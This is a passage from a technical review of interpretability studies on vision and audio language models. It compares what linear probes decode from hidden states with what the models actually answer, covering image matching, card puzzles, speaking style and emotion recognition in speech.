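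The same edits, which remove what the probe reads, had no effect on HPatches, where Qwen3-VL-8B answered 77% of the questions correctly. The model must have been using information about the match on those questions, and Zhang suggests that it reaches its answer through other channels. If so, the test can't distinguish information the model ignores from information it holds in more than one form. Jiang found the same problem when erasing a single direction.

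The edits may also have been too weak. To check, Zhang pushed the hidden state towards a letter the model had not chosen, along the direction the output head uses for that letter. A push four times the size of the natural variation along the probe's directions switched 0.8% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers on squiggles to that letter, and a push eight times the size switched 2.8%. At these strengths, even a direction that feeds directly into the answer would barely change the answers.

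The difference in accuracy is therefore better evidence than the edits. A linear probe gets 64% of the questions right from a single hidden state, while the best correction of the four letter scores gets 43%. So some of the information from comparing the images reaches the answer position but does not affect the letter scores.

### Semantic matches: most of the information stays in the image

The pattern is different on SPair-71k. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column is approximate because it is the sum of the input-matched probe's score and the difference Zhang reports.

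| Model | Answers | Calibrated answers | Input-matched probe | Privileged probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 43.8 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 60 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 35.5 | 36.9 | 31.0 | 57 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 40.7 | 40.4 | 35.1 | 49 |

The probe at the answer position scores no higher than the model's own answers, so there is no sign of a hidden correct answer there. At the image positions, a probe given the coordinates scores 14 to 26 points higher. The matching parts are not identical pixels this time, so this probe's score reflects more than the input.

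Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) had earlier found similar information in LLaVA-OneVision-7B. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, they examined value vectors, the content that attention copies from one position to another. They matched each SPair-71k point to the most similar value vector in the other image. This correctly matched 46.1% of points with the best set of value vectors, compared with 36.9% with the features the language model received from the projector. The language model seems to have made the correspondence clearer, though the 46.1% comes from the best of all its layers and attention heads.

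Zhang's claim that semantic matches never reach the answer position is too strong, since Qwen3-VL-8B could not answer 44% of the questions correctly if none did. The input-matched probe also scores lower than the calibrated answers in all three models, so it must be missing some of the information at that position. Most of the available information probably fails to get there, but the probe can't measure exactly how much.

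The privileged probe's score may overstate what the images contribute. When Zhang replaced everything except the drawn markers with grey, the probe's score fell by only 6 to 16 points in five of six combinations of model and photographic task. The only useful information left was the location of the points, which helps because matching parts often occupy similar places in two photographs. The figures in the table come from images without markers, but hidden states at image positions also encode location, so location may still help the probe.

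### Finding the heads that compare the images

An attention head is one of several units in each layer that move information between positions. If tokens in the second image look back at the first to make the comparison, particular heads should do most of the work. Zhang searched for them as follows:

1. On synthetic questions, measure how strongly each head makes an option in the second image attend to the matching shape in the first.
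2. Rank the heads by this score and block the attention from the second image to the first in the highest-ranked ones.
3. Choose how many heads to keep on development questions. This gave 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B.

Blocking these heads lowered accuracy on squiggles by 15 points in Qwen3-VL-8B and 24 in InternVL3.5-8B. But blocking also reduces total attention, which can disturb the model in other ways. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it pushed the size of the hidden states outside their normal range on 49% of a sample of 500 questions. On the rest of the sample, accuracy fell by only 3.1 points.

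Zhang therefore kept the total attention constant and changed only where it went. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a token in the second image gives 30%, 6% and 4% of its attention to three tokens in the first. Blocking sets all three to zero. Spreading the attention evenly sets each to 13.3%, which keeps the total at 40% but removes the differences between the three. The table shows how even spreading changed accuracy. The control column gives the largest drop under any version of the test for any set of control heads, which were either random heads from the same layers or heads with similar total attention to the first image.

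| Model | Questions | Accuracy before (%) | Drop for comparison heads (points) | Largest control drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 41.2 | 17.2 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HPatches | 76.2 | 32.2 | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | SPair-71k | 46.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Squiggles | 48.6 | 20.2 | 6.8 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | HPatches | 53.6 | 16.8 | 4.2 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | SPair-71k | 34.8 | −0.8 | 1.0 |

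On squiggles, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell to 24%, about chance. Its performance above chance had depended entirely on these heads, so its output does use part of the comparison on exact copies. The rest of the comparison is lost at the answer position.

On SPair-71k the heads hardly mattered, and they also distinguished the options poorly. In Qwen3-VL-8B, attention to REF from the correct option was 10.4 times that from the wrong options on squiggles, 1.9 times on HPatches and 1.3 times on SPair-71k. The wrong options mostly attended to REF too, apparently because it was the only marked place in the first image. When Zhang drew unlabelled markers at the other locations, the wrong options' attention shifted to those.

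Zhang infers that the models compare semantic matches only weakly. However, the search used synthetic shapes, so it could have missed other heads that compare object parts such as bicycle pedals. The models answer SPair-71k questions above chance, mostly without using the heads Zhang found.

### What the repair says about the location

If weak comparison is the problem, training the heads to compare better should help. Zhang used 2,000 SPair-71k questions to train small additions to the weights that determine where these heads attend. The additions amount to about 0.02% of each model's parameters. The table gives percentage accuracy on new SPair-71k questions.

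| What Zhang trained | Qwen3-VL-8B | InternVL3.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| Comparison heads | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7 | 58.4 |
| Attention in every layer, similar number of parameters | 79.2 | 72.8 |

The gains of 28 and 25 points are large for so little training. They carried over to HPatches, where Qwen3-VL-8B rose from 78% to 93%. But InternVL3.5-8B's accuracy on squiggles fell from 53% to 37%.

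The repair proves that the image features can support much higher accuracy and that the language model can make better use of them when its attention is changed. It provides much less evidence about these particular heads. Random heads in the same layers produced 87% of the gain in Qwen3-VL-8B and 92% in InternVL3.5-8B, and training attention in every layer worked even better. The chosen heads' advantage over random ones, 3.6 and 2.1 points respectively, is statistically reliable but small. As in the earlier fine-tuning experiments, the gain doesn't show which component failed.

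A transplant experiment gives better evidence that the heads matter. Zhang copied only the comparison heads' attention patterns for the second image from the model trained in every layer into the original model. This recovered 35% to 51% of the gain from training in Qwen3-VL-8B over three training runs, and 21% to 30% in InternVL3.5-8B. Random heads recovered at most 7%. The original model can therefore turn a good comparison into a correct letter when these heads supply one. Restoring the heads' old attention patterns in the trained model removed at most 17% of the gain, so training had also opened other routes to the correct answer.

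Most of the transplanted improvement came from the hidden states that the heads received. When the heads kept their original weights but received the trained model's hidden states, their attention patterns gave 83% of the transplant's effect in Qwen3-VL-8B and 86% in InternVL3.5-8B. At least part of the problem therefore seems to lie before the heads, in features that don't yet represent two pedals as similar. Training that could change any part of the model mainly changed the heads' input, whereas Zhang stresses the comparison itself as a limiting factor.

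### When the model has every fact

*All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* required models to combine many facts at once, a larger computation than comparing two points. The models saw a grid of up to eight cards, each listing an item's cost, weight, value, colour, type and compatible items. With four or more cards, they had to choose three items that stayed within the budgets, met rules on colour and type, and were all compatible. Only one combination was valid. Eight cards allow 56 combinations of three, so a random choice would succeed 1.8% of the time.

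Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered questions about individual cards almost perfectly. In 362 of 400 eight-card grids, it got every detail of every card right, but it chose a valid combination in only 5.8% of those. Gemma-3-27B made no mistakes on single cards but solved 19.75% of the eight-card grids. It solved 33.5% when it received the facts as text, so poor vision explains only part of the failure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked out the right cards from descriptions 97.5% of the time but solved only 12.25% of the selection problems, so finding the cards wasn't the main difficulty.

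The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt, in four Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3 models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. One kind predicted whether a given card belonged to the valid combination, and the other predicted whether the model would answer correctly. With eight cards, the AUROC was 0.69 to 0.73 for membership and 0.52 to 0.61 for correctness.

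Membership was much easier to decode with four cards, but a probe may be able to do this without the solution. The compatibility rule alone leaves an average of 1.19 valid combinations, so identifying which card has few compatible partners would nearly determine membership. With eight cards, low cost could be a similarly useful clue. The probes also classify each card separately, so the cards they classify as members may not satisfy the rules together.

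For the patching experiment, the researchers made one wrong card attractive by giving it a low cost and the required colour, but kept it incompatible with the others. They used only cases where the model solved the original grid but failed on the altered one. They then replaced the altered grid's hidden states at every prompt position with those from the original grid, or from an unrelated grid as a control. These are the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 99 four-card cases.

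| Layer of replacement (numbered from 0) | Valid answers, original grid (%) | Valid answers, unrelated grid (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 0 |
| 24 | 88 | 0 |
| 27 | 3 | 2 |

The early recovery is expected, because replacing every prompt state near the start is almost the same as showing the model the original grid, as with the whole-sequence patches on the blue bananas. Recovery collapses later because the experiment didn't replace the states of the words the model was generating, and by layer 27 those states apparently already held the information they needed from the altered grid. The choice therefore depends on the prompt states until somewhere between layers 24 and 27. These results don't show that a failed run contained the right combination, because the correct states came from a successful one.

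Other results suggest that the models hadn't worked out the combination. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B transcribed the cards and an ordinary program searched the transcript for a valid set, accuracy on eight cards rose from 11.75% to 96.75%. The model could read the cards but had trouble searching them for a set.

Written reasoning let a model do much of that search itself. On 195 eight-card grids, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct scored 5.6% when it answered immediately and 48.2% when it reasoned first. The paper treats the remaining errors as a gap that persists despite explicit reasoning, but only 53.3% of the replies contained a final answer the scorer could read, and about 90% of those answers were valid. The same technique had made this model family worse at matching squiggles, probably because words can describe a cost or a colour exactly, but not a random curve.

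## Tone of voice: following speaking style from the audio encoder to the answer

A speaker's words and voice may suggest different moods. In *Heard but Not Heeded*, Koduru, Singh and colleagues (2026) kept the words constant and traced speaking style through four open models, from the audio encoder to the written answer.

### The same sentences in seven styles

The recordings come from Expresso, a dataset in which speakers read the same sentences in different styles, so a probe can't guess the style from the wording the way it might have guessed "above" for a window and a sink. The researchers used four speakers and seven styles: confused, default, enunciated, happy, laughing, sad and whispering.

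At each layer, they averaged the hidden states over the audio positions, trained a linear probe on three speakers and tested it on the fourth. They did this four times, leaving out a different speaker each time. Chance accuracy is 14.3%.

Whisper-large-v2 is a speech recogniser. The researchers studied only its encoder, where probe accuracy peaked at 83.5%. Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B ("Omni" below) each connect an encoder derived from Whisper to a Qwen language model, but Omni was also trained to generate speech. Chroma-4B has an audio encoder, a language model called the thinker, and further parts that produce speech in a cloned voice. Chroma's three decoder figures in the table come from the parts that produce speech. All figures in the table are percentages.

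| Stage | Qwen2-Audio | Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, best encoder layer | 82.0 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Probe, after the projector | 78.5 | 81.3 | no separate projector |
| Probe, start of decoder | 78.5 | 81.2 | 57.2 |
| Probe, middle of decoder | 79.1 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Probe, end of decoder | 78.7 | 73.6 | 59.5 |
| Model's answers | 19.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |

Accuracy drops by about 4 points at the projector in each of the two Qwen models. After that, it stays level in Qwen2-Audio and declines gradually in Omni, while in Chroma it drops, recovers and drops again. Small neural networks, tested at 19 layers, did no better than the linear probes at any of them.

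At the end of the decoder, probes identify style more accurately from Qwen2-Audio than from Omni, yet Omni's answers are far more accurate. One reason may be that the probes read the audio positions, which can no longer affect the answer by then. Omni may already have moved the style information to the answer position, which Koduru and colleagues did not probe separately.

### Similar arrangements, different styles

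Koduru and colleagues also compared styles using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of hidden states are arranged. Suppose the rows of X are the states for several sentences spoken happily, and the rows of Y are the states for the same sentences whispered. After subtracting each set's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A score of 1 means that the sentences have the same arrangement in both styles, apart from rotation and overall size.

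Subtracting the averages can remove the difference that a probe uses. For example, the happy versions of three sentences might give the states (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the whispered versions (1, 5), (2, 5) and (3, 5). Subtracting each set's average turns both sets into (−1, 0), (0, 0) and (1, 0), so CKA is 1. A probe that reads the second coordinate of the original states still separates the styles perfectly.

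This explains how CKA between styles stayed between 0.92 and 1.00 throughout Whisper's encoder while probes identified the style with up to 83.5% accuracy. CKA can also fall without much loss of information. It dropped from about 0.95 to 0.60 at Qwen2-Audio's projector because a linear map can stretch some directions more than others and still leave the style readable.

The researchers correctly conclude from Whisper that high CKA doesn't mean the information is absent, but they don't apply this to Chroma. They left the thinker's 36 layers out of the probing because CKA there was close to 1, and concluded that style had collapsed before reaching the language model. Yet Chroma correctly described 51% of the laughing recordings, so some information about style must have reached whatever produced its answers. The later recovery from 57.2% to 79.9% also needs explaining. Either averaging the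 states at the start of the decoder hid information that was present at individual positions, or the information arrived by another route.

### Predicting the hidden state from the speaker

A property can be easy to decode even if it accounts for little of the variation in a hidden state. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, measured this with an encoding probe, which works in the opposite direction from an ordinary probe. It predicts the hidden state from a list of features, including the speaker's identity, the speech sound and acoustic measurements such as pitch and loudness. The researchers then remove one feature, refit the probe and see how much worse it does:

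contribution of speaker = unexplained variance without speaker − unexplained variance with all features

Since the acoustic measurements stay in the probe, the speaker's identity gets credit only for what it adds to them.

Suppose speech sounds account for 99% of the variance in a hidden state, and the speaker's identity accounts for the remaining 1%, along a separate direction. An ordinary probe can identify the speaker perfectly from that 1%.

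The results for wav2vec2-base, a speech model trained on unlabelled audio, are similar. An ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy at the last layer, but removing speaker identity from the encoding probe had less effect than removing either acoustics or speech sounds. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to identify speakers, its top layers encoded almost nothing but speaker identity. Speech sounds contributed very little there, although a probe could still decode them.

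The method controls only for the acoustic features on the list. These describe 20-millisecond slices of sound, and a linear classifier identified the speaker from them only 6.1% of the time, so they leave out much of what makes a voice recognisable. Larger sets of features also tend to show larger contributions. When Shen and colleagues reduced their 100 word-meaning features to 25, the contribution of those features fell to about 57% of its original size. A small contribution doesn't mean that a model makes no use of speaker information, since later layers can rely on a direction with little variance.

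### What counted as a correct answer

The models' overall accuracy hides large differences between styles. All figures are percentages.

| Style | Qwen2-Audio | Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whispering | 1.2 | 93.9 | 14.8 |
| Laughing | 17.4 | 85.1 | 51.2 |
| Happy | 13.6 | 44.0 | 19.4 |
| Sad | 3.8 | 30.4 | 1.7 |
| Confused | 1.0 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| Default | 54.2 | 66.6 | 28.6 |
| Enunciated | 46.6 | 52.2 | 36.8 |

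The probes learned the seven labels from labelled recordings, whereas the models had to describe the tone in their own words. Koduru and colleagues sorted the replies by keyword into 11 categories, which include "angry", "neutral" and "sleepy" but not "enunciated" or "default". The scores for enunciated speech suggest that "neutral" counted as correct for it, and presumably for default speech too. If so, the 14.3% chance level is too low a baseline for the answers, because a model that always replied "neutral" would score two-sevenths, or 28.6%. Qwen2-Audio and Chroma both scored less than that.

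The scoring could also mark a model wrong when it had responded to the voice. Omni described one recording labelled sad as "sleepy", which fits slow, quiet speech. A trained probe would have learned to call such speech sad, so the raw gap of about 32 points between the best probe and Omni's answers overstates how much information Omni failed to use. The image probes had a similar advantage from training.

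In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) defend comparing trained probes with answers from a model that wasn't trained on the task. They argue that labelled data calibrates the probe as a measuring instrument and isn't help that the model was denied. To check what the probe learns by itself, they suggest running it on states that lack the relevant information. For example, a probe on the text model Qwen3.8 27B predicted which words a reader would emphasise with 66.7% accuracy, compared with 62.9% when given each word without its context.

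That check helps establish what the hidden states contain, but a model may still answer badly because it can't do the task as set. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis gave the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Audio a recording and asked it to rate each word's emphasis on three levels. It scored 39.2% with the recording and 43.1% without it, while always choosing the most common level would have scored 48.0%. A probe on the base version's language model reached 74.4%. But when the instruction-tuned version could answer freely, it mostly repeated the words without rating them, so much of this gap may come from its failure to follow the instructions.

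### The leakage ratio

To find out whether the answers depended on the words or the voice, Koduru and colleagues used normalised mutual information (NMI). This is zero when two things are unrelated and grows as one becomes more predictable from the other. They combined two NMI values into a leakage ratio:

leakage = NMI(answer, sentence) / [NMI(answer, sentence) + NMI(answer, style)]

In the example below, three imaginary models label four sentences, each recorded once in a happy voice and once in a sad voice. In each pair of answers, the one for the happy recording comes first.

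| Sentence | Follows the words | Follows the voice | Tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | happy / happy | happy / sad | happy / happy |
| B | happy / happy | happy / sad | happy / sad |
| C | sad / sad | happy / sad | sad / happy |
| D | sad / sad | happy / sad | sad / sad |
| Information shared with sentence (bits) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Information shared with style (bits) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leakage ratio | 1 | 0 | 1 |

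The ratio works for the first two models, but it also makes the coin appear to depend entirely on the words. Each sentence has so few recordings that answers often agree by chance, and the measure counts this agreement as an influence of the sentence. Each style has many more recordings, so these coincidences mostly cancel out.

Koduru and colleagues recognise that the ratio is biased towards content. They recalculated it after grouping the sentences by vocabulary into seven clusters, to match the number of styles.

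| Measure | Qwen2-Audio | Omni | Chroma |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMI with sentence | 0.234 | 0.140 | 0.254 |
| NMI with style | 0.006 | 0.374 | 0.047 |
| Leakage ratio | 0.977 | 0.272 | 0.844 |
| Leakage ratio, seven clusters | 0.787 | 0.020 | 0.318 |

The order of the models stays the same, but Chroma moves from mostly following the words to mostly following the voice. Clustering probably understates the influence of the words, since it discards differences between sentences in the same cluster. Even so, Chroma's place in the paper's division into "content driven" and "acoustic driven" models is uncertain.

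The evidence about Qwen2-Audio is stronger and doesn't depend on the ratio. The model's answers share almost no information with the speaking style, so no relabelling could make them accurate. When the same sentences were spoken in different styles, its description of the tone barely changed. Under this prompt, Qwen2-Audio makes almost no use of the style information that probes can decode from it.

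The researchers also found seven sentences for which all three models gave the same answer in every style, including "Happy reading!" They take this to confirm that emotional words can override the voice. But the prompt also asked what the person was saying, so a model may have quoted the sentence. Unless the researchers removed such quotations, their keyword search would have found "happy" in them, however the model described the tone.

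### Does learning to speak make the difference?

Koduru and colleagues attribute Omni's better answers mainly to its training in speech generation, which favours preserving the sound of a voice. They argue that Qwen2-Audio is a good comparison because its architecture is nearly identical. However, Omni has a multi-layer projector, Qwen2-Audio has a single linear one, and their language models differ. Chroma also generates speech, yet its answers are little better than Qwen2-Audio's. The researchers explain that voice cloning preserves style for speech but not for text. That may be true, but it leaves Omni as the only model that supports their explanation. Chroma also differs in its training data, which *FlashLabs Chroma 1.0* (2026) describes as entirely synthetic.

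Results from another benchmark suggest that generating speech does not make a model follow the voice in general. *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?* (Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani, 2026) presents VoxParadox, a set of 2,000 questions about recordings in which the words make a false claim about the voice, such as an elderly speaker claiming to be a child. Omni chose the answer that matched the voice only 7.95% of the time, compared with 14.85% for Qwen2-Audio. OpenAI's GPT-4o Audio, which also generates speech, scored 8.6% and agreed with the false claim on 81.55% of the questions.

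The two tests probably give different results because of the words spoken. An Expresso sentence about the weather gives no clue to how the speaker sounds, so Omni has to use the voice. In VoxParadox, the words suggest an answer, and Omni usually gives that answer instead of relying on the voice.

Qwen2-Audio can also learn to use information in a speaker's voice without learning to generate speech. Fine-tuning on other questions about voices raised its VoxParadox score to 45.7%. Giving the language model features from several encoder layers, instead of only the last, raised it to 68.65%. On pitch comparisons, the model scored 36.5% with ordinary fine-tuning and 99.5% with the extra layers. Much of the problem with pitch therefore lay in the features the language model received.

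Koduru and colleagues tried a smaller repair by retraining only Qwen2-Audio's projector to make style easier to classify and content harder. The accuracy of the model's answers fell from 19.7% to 18.0%, and from 17.4% to 0.4% on laughing recordings. They conclude that no linear projector can separate style from content. But the training did not include the language model's prediction task, so the new projector may have produced features that the language model couldn't use.

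### Words against voice

Reversing a recording makes the words unintelligible but preserves properties such as pitch and volume. When Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani reversed the recordings in VoxParadox, GPT-4o Audio's accuracy rose from 8.6% to 43.9%. The model must already have been able to detect some of these properties, and the words were misleading it.

Adding text can have the opposite effect, even if the text contains nothing new. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested models on emotional recordings of neutral sentences. Omni identified the emotion 34.0% of the time from the audio alone, but only 19.8% of the time when given a transcript as well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, improved from 34.9% to 41.7% with the transcript.

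In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), audio models performed at chance when detecting pain from the speaker's voice in neutral sentences, but almost perfectly when the speaker described the pain in words. Without a probe or another test of the same voices, the poor result could mean either that the models encoded the vocal signs of pain but didn't use them, or that they didn't encode them at all.

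Banerjee, Guntakala and colleagues (2026), in *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict*, combined a probe with an intervention. They paired recordings with text that made a false claim about the voice and gave both to Qwen2-Audio. The probe identified the speaker's gender with 100% accuracy, so the model had that information. Yet in a free-form test, every answer followed the false claim. When the researchers blocked attention from the generated words to the claim in layers 10 to 21, that share fell to 38%. In multiple-choice questions, blocking only the direct connection from the answer position to the claim had no effect, apparently because other positions had already copied the claim.

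Editing the voice information itself also changes answers. Peng and Nuchged (*Represented but Ignored*, 2026) shifted the answers of four audio models, including Omni, by adding a direction for a particular emotion or intonation at the answer position. Strong edits also shifted the answers for some recordings without that emotion or intonation, so the edits steered the models but did not selectively correct their mistakes.

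A model may also use the voice for one question and disregard it for another. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) played commercial voice systems a caller who was crying but insisted that everything was fine. When asked directly, Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni Plus called the speaker distressed in all 20 runs, and in none of the runs with a calm version of the same words. But when acting as an emergency dispatcher, it ended the call with the crying caller in all five runs. GPT Realtime 2 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live behaved similarly. Each direct test repeated the same synthetic clip, so the 20 runs don't show how well the systems would recognise distress in other voices.

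An instruction not to rely on the words alone helped in one situation but not in another. With it, Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in all five runs and GPT Realtime 2 in four stopped a bank transfer that a frightened customer had approved. Both still ended every call with the crying caller, although the instruction made the systems mention the caller's distress more often.

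## Emotion in speech: splitting the gap into its parts

Information about a speaker's voice can fade on its way through a model, as speaking style seemed to in Chroma. It can also reach the answer position without producing the right answer. Peng and Nuchged (2026) study this second problem in *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models*. They split the gap between a probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy into parts that need different repairs.

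### Four accuracies at one token

The researchers tested five open models with 5.6 to 9.8 billion parameters: Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Audio-Flamingo-3, Kimi-Audio and Phi-4-MM. Each model was given a recording and chose a letter from A to D to indicate whether the speaker sounded happy, sad, angry or neutral. The recordings were 4,900 clips of 91 speakers from the CREMA-D corpus and 10,073 clips of 10 speakers from VESUS. In both, actors read the same sentences in different emotions, so the words reveal little about the emotion. The researchers used four versions of the prompt for every clip, rotating which letter stood for which emotion.

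At the token where the model gives its letter, the researchers measured four accuracies:

- A(answer) is the accuracy of the letter the model generates.
- A(option) is the accuracy of picking whichever of the four letters has the highest logit.
- A(rule) is the accuracy of a linear rule trained to predict the emotion from the differences between the four logits.
- A(state) is the accuracy of a linear probe trained on the whole hidden state.

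The rule and the probe were always tested on speakers who were absent from their training data. The gap then splits as follows:

A(state) − A(answer) = [A(option) − A(answer)] + [A(rule) − A(option)] + [A(state) − A(rule)]

The middle terms cancel, so the parts always add up to the whole gap. The first bracketed part would be large if a model often replied with something other than a letter, but it was practically zero throughout. This result depended on reading the logits for tokens the model produces, because Audio-Flamingo-3 always answers with a token that joins the letter to a bracket rather than a bare letter.

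Peng and Nuchged call the other two parts the decision-rule gap and the readout-coverage gap. The table gives accuracy in per cent and the gaps in percentage points. It leaves out A(option), which equals the accuracy of the answers.

| Model | Corpus | Answers | Rule on logits | Probe on state | Decision-rule gap | Coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | CREMA-D | 90.6 | 94.3 | 94.9 | 3.7 | 0.6 |
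| Qwen2-Audio | CREMA-D | 70.3 | 90.0 | 95.9 | 19.7 | 6.0 |
| Omni | CREMA-D | 52.7 | 73.3 | 87.1 | 20.7 | 13.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | CREMA-D | 39.9 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 18.6 | 27.2 |
| Phi-4-MM | CREMA-D | 27.9 | 35.4 | 72.2 | 7.5 | 36.8 |
| Audio-Flamingo-3 | VESUS | 56.7 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 6.7 | 6.2 |
| Kimi-Audio | VESUS | 37.0 | 41.0 | 66.8 | 4.0 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | VESUS | 36.8 | 43.6 | 60.3 | 6.8 | 16.7 |
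| Omni | VESUS | 35.9 | 43.0 | 62.9 | 7.1 | 19.9 |
| Phi-4-MM | VESUS | 25.9 | 28.6 | 56.6 | 2.6 | 28.0 |

On CREMA-D, Qwen2-Audio's answers are 25.7 points less accurate than the probe. A better rule for choosing among the same four logits would recover 19.7 of those points, so most of the loss occurs when the model turns its scores into a choice. Phi-4-MM's gap is 44.3 points, and a better rule would recover only 7.5 of them, so its four logits contain little information about the emotion.

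On average, the decision-rule gap accounts for 9.7 points and the coverage gap for 18.1. Which gap is larger depends on the recordings as well as the model, since Qwen2-Audio has a larger decision-rule gap on CREMA-D and a larger coverage gap on VESUS.

The coverage gap is harder to interpret because the probe has thousands of inputs and the rule has three, which may explain part of the probe's advantage. But a more flexible rule doesn't remove the gap. When Peng and Nuchged replaced the linear rule with a small neural network, Phi-4-MM's score on CREMA-D rose only from 35.4% to 37.6%.

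Gaps between probes and multiple-choice answers also occur in text models, where they vary widely by subject. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (Park, Pyun and Jo, 2025) found that a probe on Qwen2.5 7B beat the model's answers by 21.3 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but by only 0.2 on science and mathematics questions. The paper did not separate the two kinds of gap, and some of what it measured may come from the decision rule. In one set of social-bias questions, "undetermined" was the right answer about half the time, but Llama 3.1 8B chose it at most 27% of the time.

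### Correcting a preference for one option

A model can fail to use the information in its logits because it favours one option whatever the recording. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested 20 text models and traced much of this kind of bias to a preference for particular option letters. They estimated the preference by rearranging the options on a small sample of questions, without needing to know the correct answers.

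An older method gives the model an empty input such as "N/A" and treats the resulting probabilities as its bias. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Batch Calibration*, found that this can fail when a question compares two texts, because the model may reasonably predict that two "N/A" texts agree. Zhou, Wan and colleagues proposed averaging the model's probabilities over a batch of real inputs instead, and Peng and Nuchged use this version.

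Let p(k) be the average probability the model gives to option k over all recordings with the same prompt, after rescaling so that the four options add up to 1. The correction adds an offset to each option's logit:

b(k) = −log p(k) + [log p(1) + log p(2) + log p(3) + log p(4)] / 4

The part in brackets is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option wins. It makes the offsets add up to zero, which limits how far they shift the options relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model puts half its probability on "neutral":

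| | Happy | Sad | Angry | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all recordings | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Offset | +0.75 | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.86 |
| One recording, before correction | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| The same recording, after correction | 0.58 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

For this recording, "happy" is three times as likely as usual and "neutral" is slightly less likely than usual, so the correction changes the answer from "neutral" to "happy".

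Peng and Nuchged added the offsets while the models were generating their answers, and accuracy rose in all ten conditions. The smallest and largest gains were both on CREMA-D, at 1.0 point for Audio-Flamingo-3 and 13.9 points for Omni. On the same corpus, Qwen2-Audio rose from 70.3% to 81.8% and Phi-4-MM from 27.9% to 31.9%. The correction recovered between 27% and 87% of the decision-rule gap, and the three conditions with the largest gaps also gained the most. This is good evidence that a fixed preference causes part of the problem. In the image-matching study, calibrating the letter scores helped Qwen3-VL-8B much less.

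The formula assumes that the four emotions are equally common. If half the recordings were neutral, an average of 0.50 would not indicate bias, and the correction would turn many right answers into wrong ones. The assumption is safe here, since the largest class makes up 25.9% of CREMA-D and 25.0% of VESUS. To apply the correction in ordinary use, someone would need a batch of similar recordings and a good idea of how common each emotion is among them.

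Removing a preference for a letter doesn't make the answers stable. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked 41 text models each question several times, moving every option through every position. They prove that a common measure of bias, the standard deviation of how often a model picks each letter, is the product of two quantities:

overall unevenness = share of questions whose answer changes × unevenness among those answers

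A model could score 0.04 because 40% of its answers change with a mild lean of 0.10, or because 10% change with a strong lean of 0.40. Corrections like those used here mainly reduced the lean, and almost as many answers still changed. Combining the probabilities from each order with those from its reverse removed about a third of the changes, but partly by making the model give the same wrong answer every time. A corrected speech model may therefore still give different answers about the same recording when the letters stand for different emotions.

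### Information outside the option directions

No correction to the four logits can close the coverage gap, and the reason is geometric. If x is the final hidden state after normalisation, and w(A) and w(B) are the output head's rows for two letters, then

logit(A) − logit(B) = [w(A) − w(B)] · x

Four letters have three independent differences of this kind, so only three directions in the hidden state affect how the options compare. Any part of x at right angles to all three leaves the comparison unchanged.

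In a smaller example, let x have three coordinates, and let the rows for "happy" and "sad" be (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). "Happy" scores higher than "sad" if x₁ is greater than x₂, and x₃ has no effect, like the coordinate that the output head didn't use in the first toy model. Adding 5 to both x₁ and x₂ doesn't change which of the two scores higher, but it makes both more likely relative to other words in the vocabulary. For the same reason, with four letters, four directions affect the logits but only three affect their order.

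A real hidden state can contain an answer that its output head doesn't favour. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a hidden state from an early training stage of the text model Pythia-1B, taken after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The output head from that stage gave "is" a higher logit than "are", but the output head from the end of training, applied to the same hidden state, favoured "are". In small models trained from scratch, raising the learning rate of the output head alone closed this sort of gap sooner.

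Peng and Nuchged looked for emotion information outside the option directions. They worked one to four layers below the top of each language model, because at the top such information can't affect the choice. To make the comparison fair, they gave every probe three dimensions. One probe used the three option directions, and another used three random directions outside them. For the third, they trained a classifier on everything outside the option directions and kept the three directions it relied on most. The table gives percentage accuracy on CREMA-D for new speakers.

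| Model | Option directions | Random outside directions | Selected outside directions |
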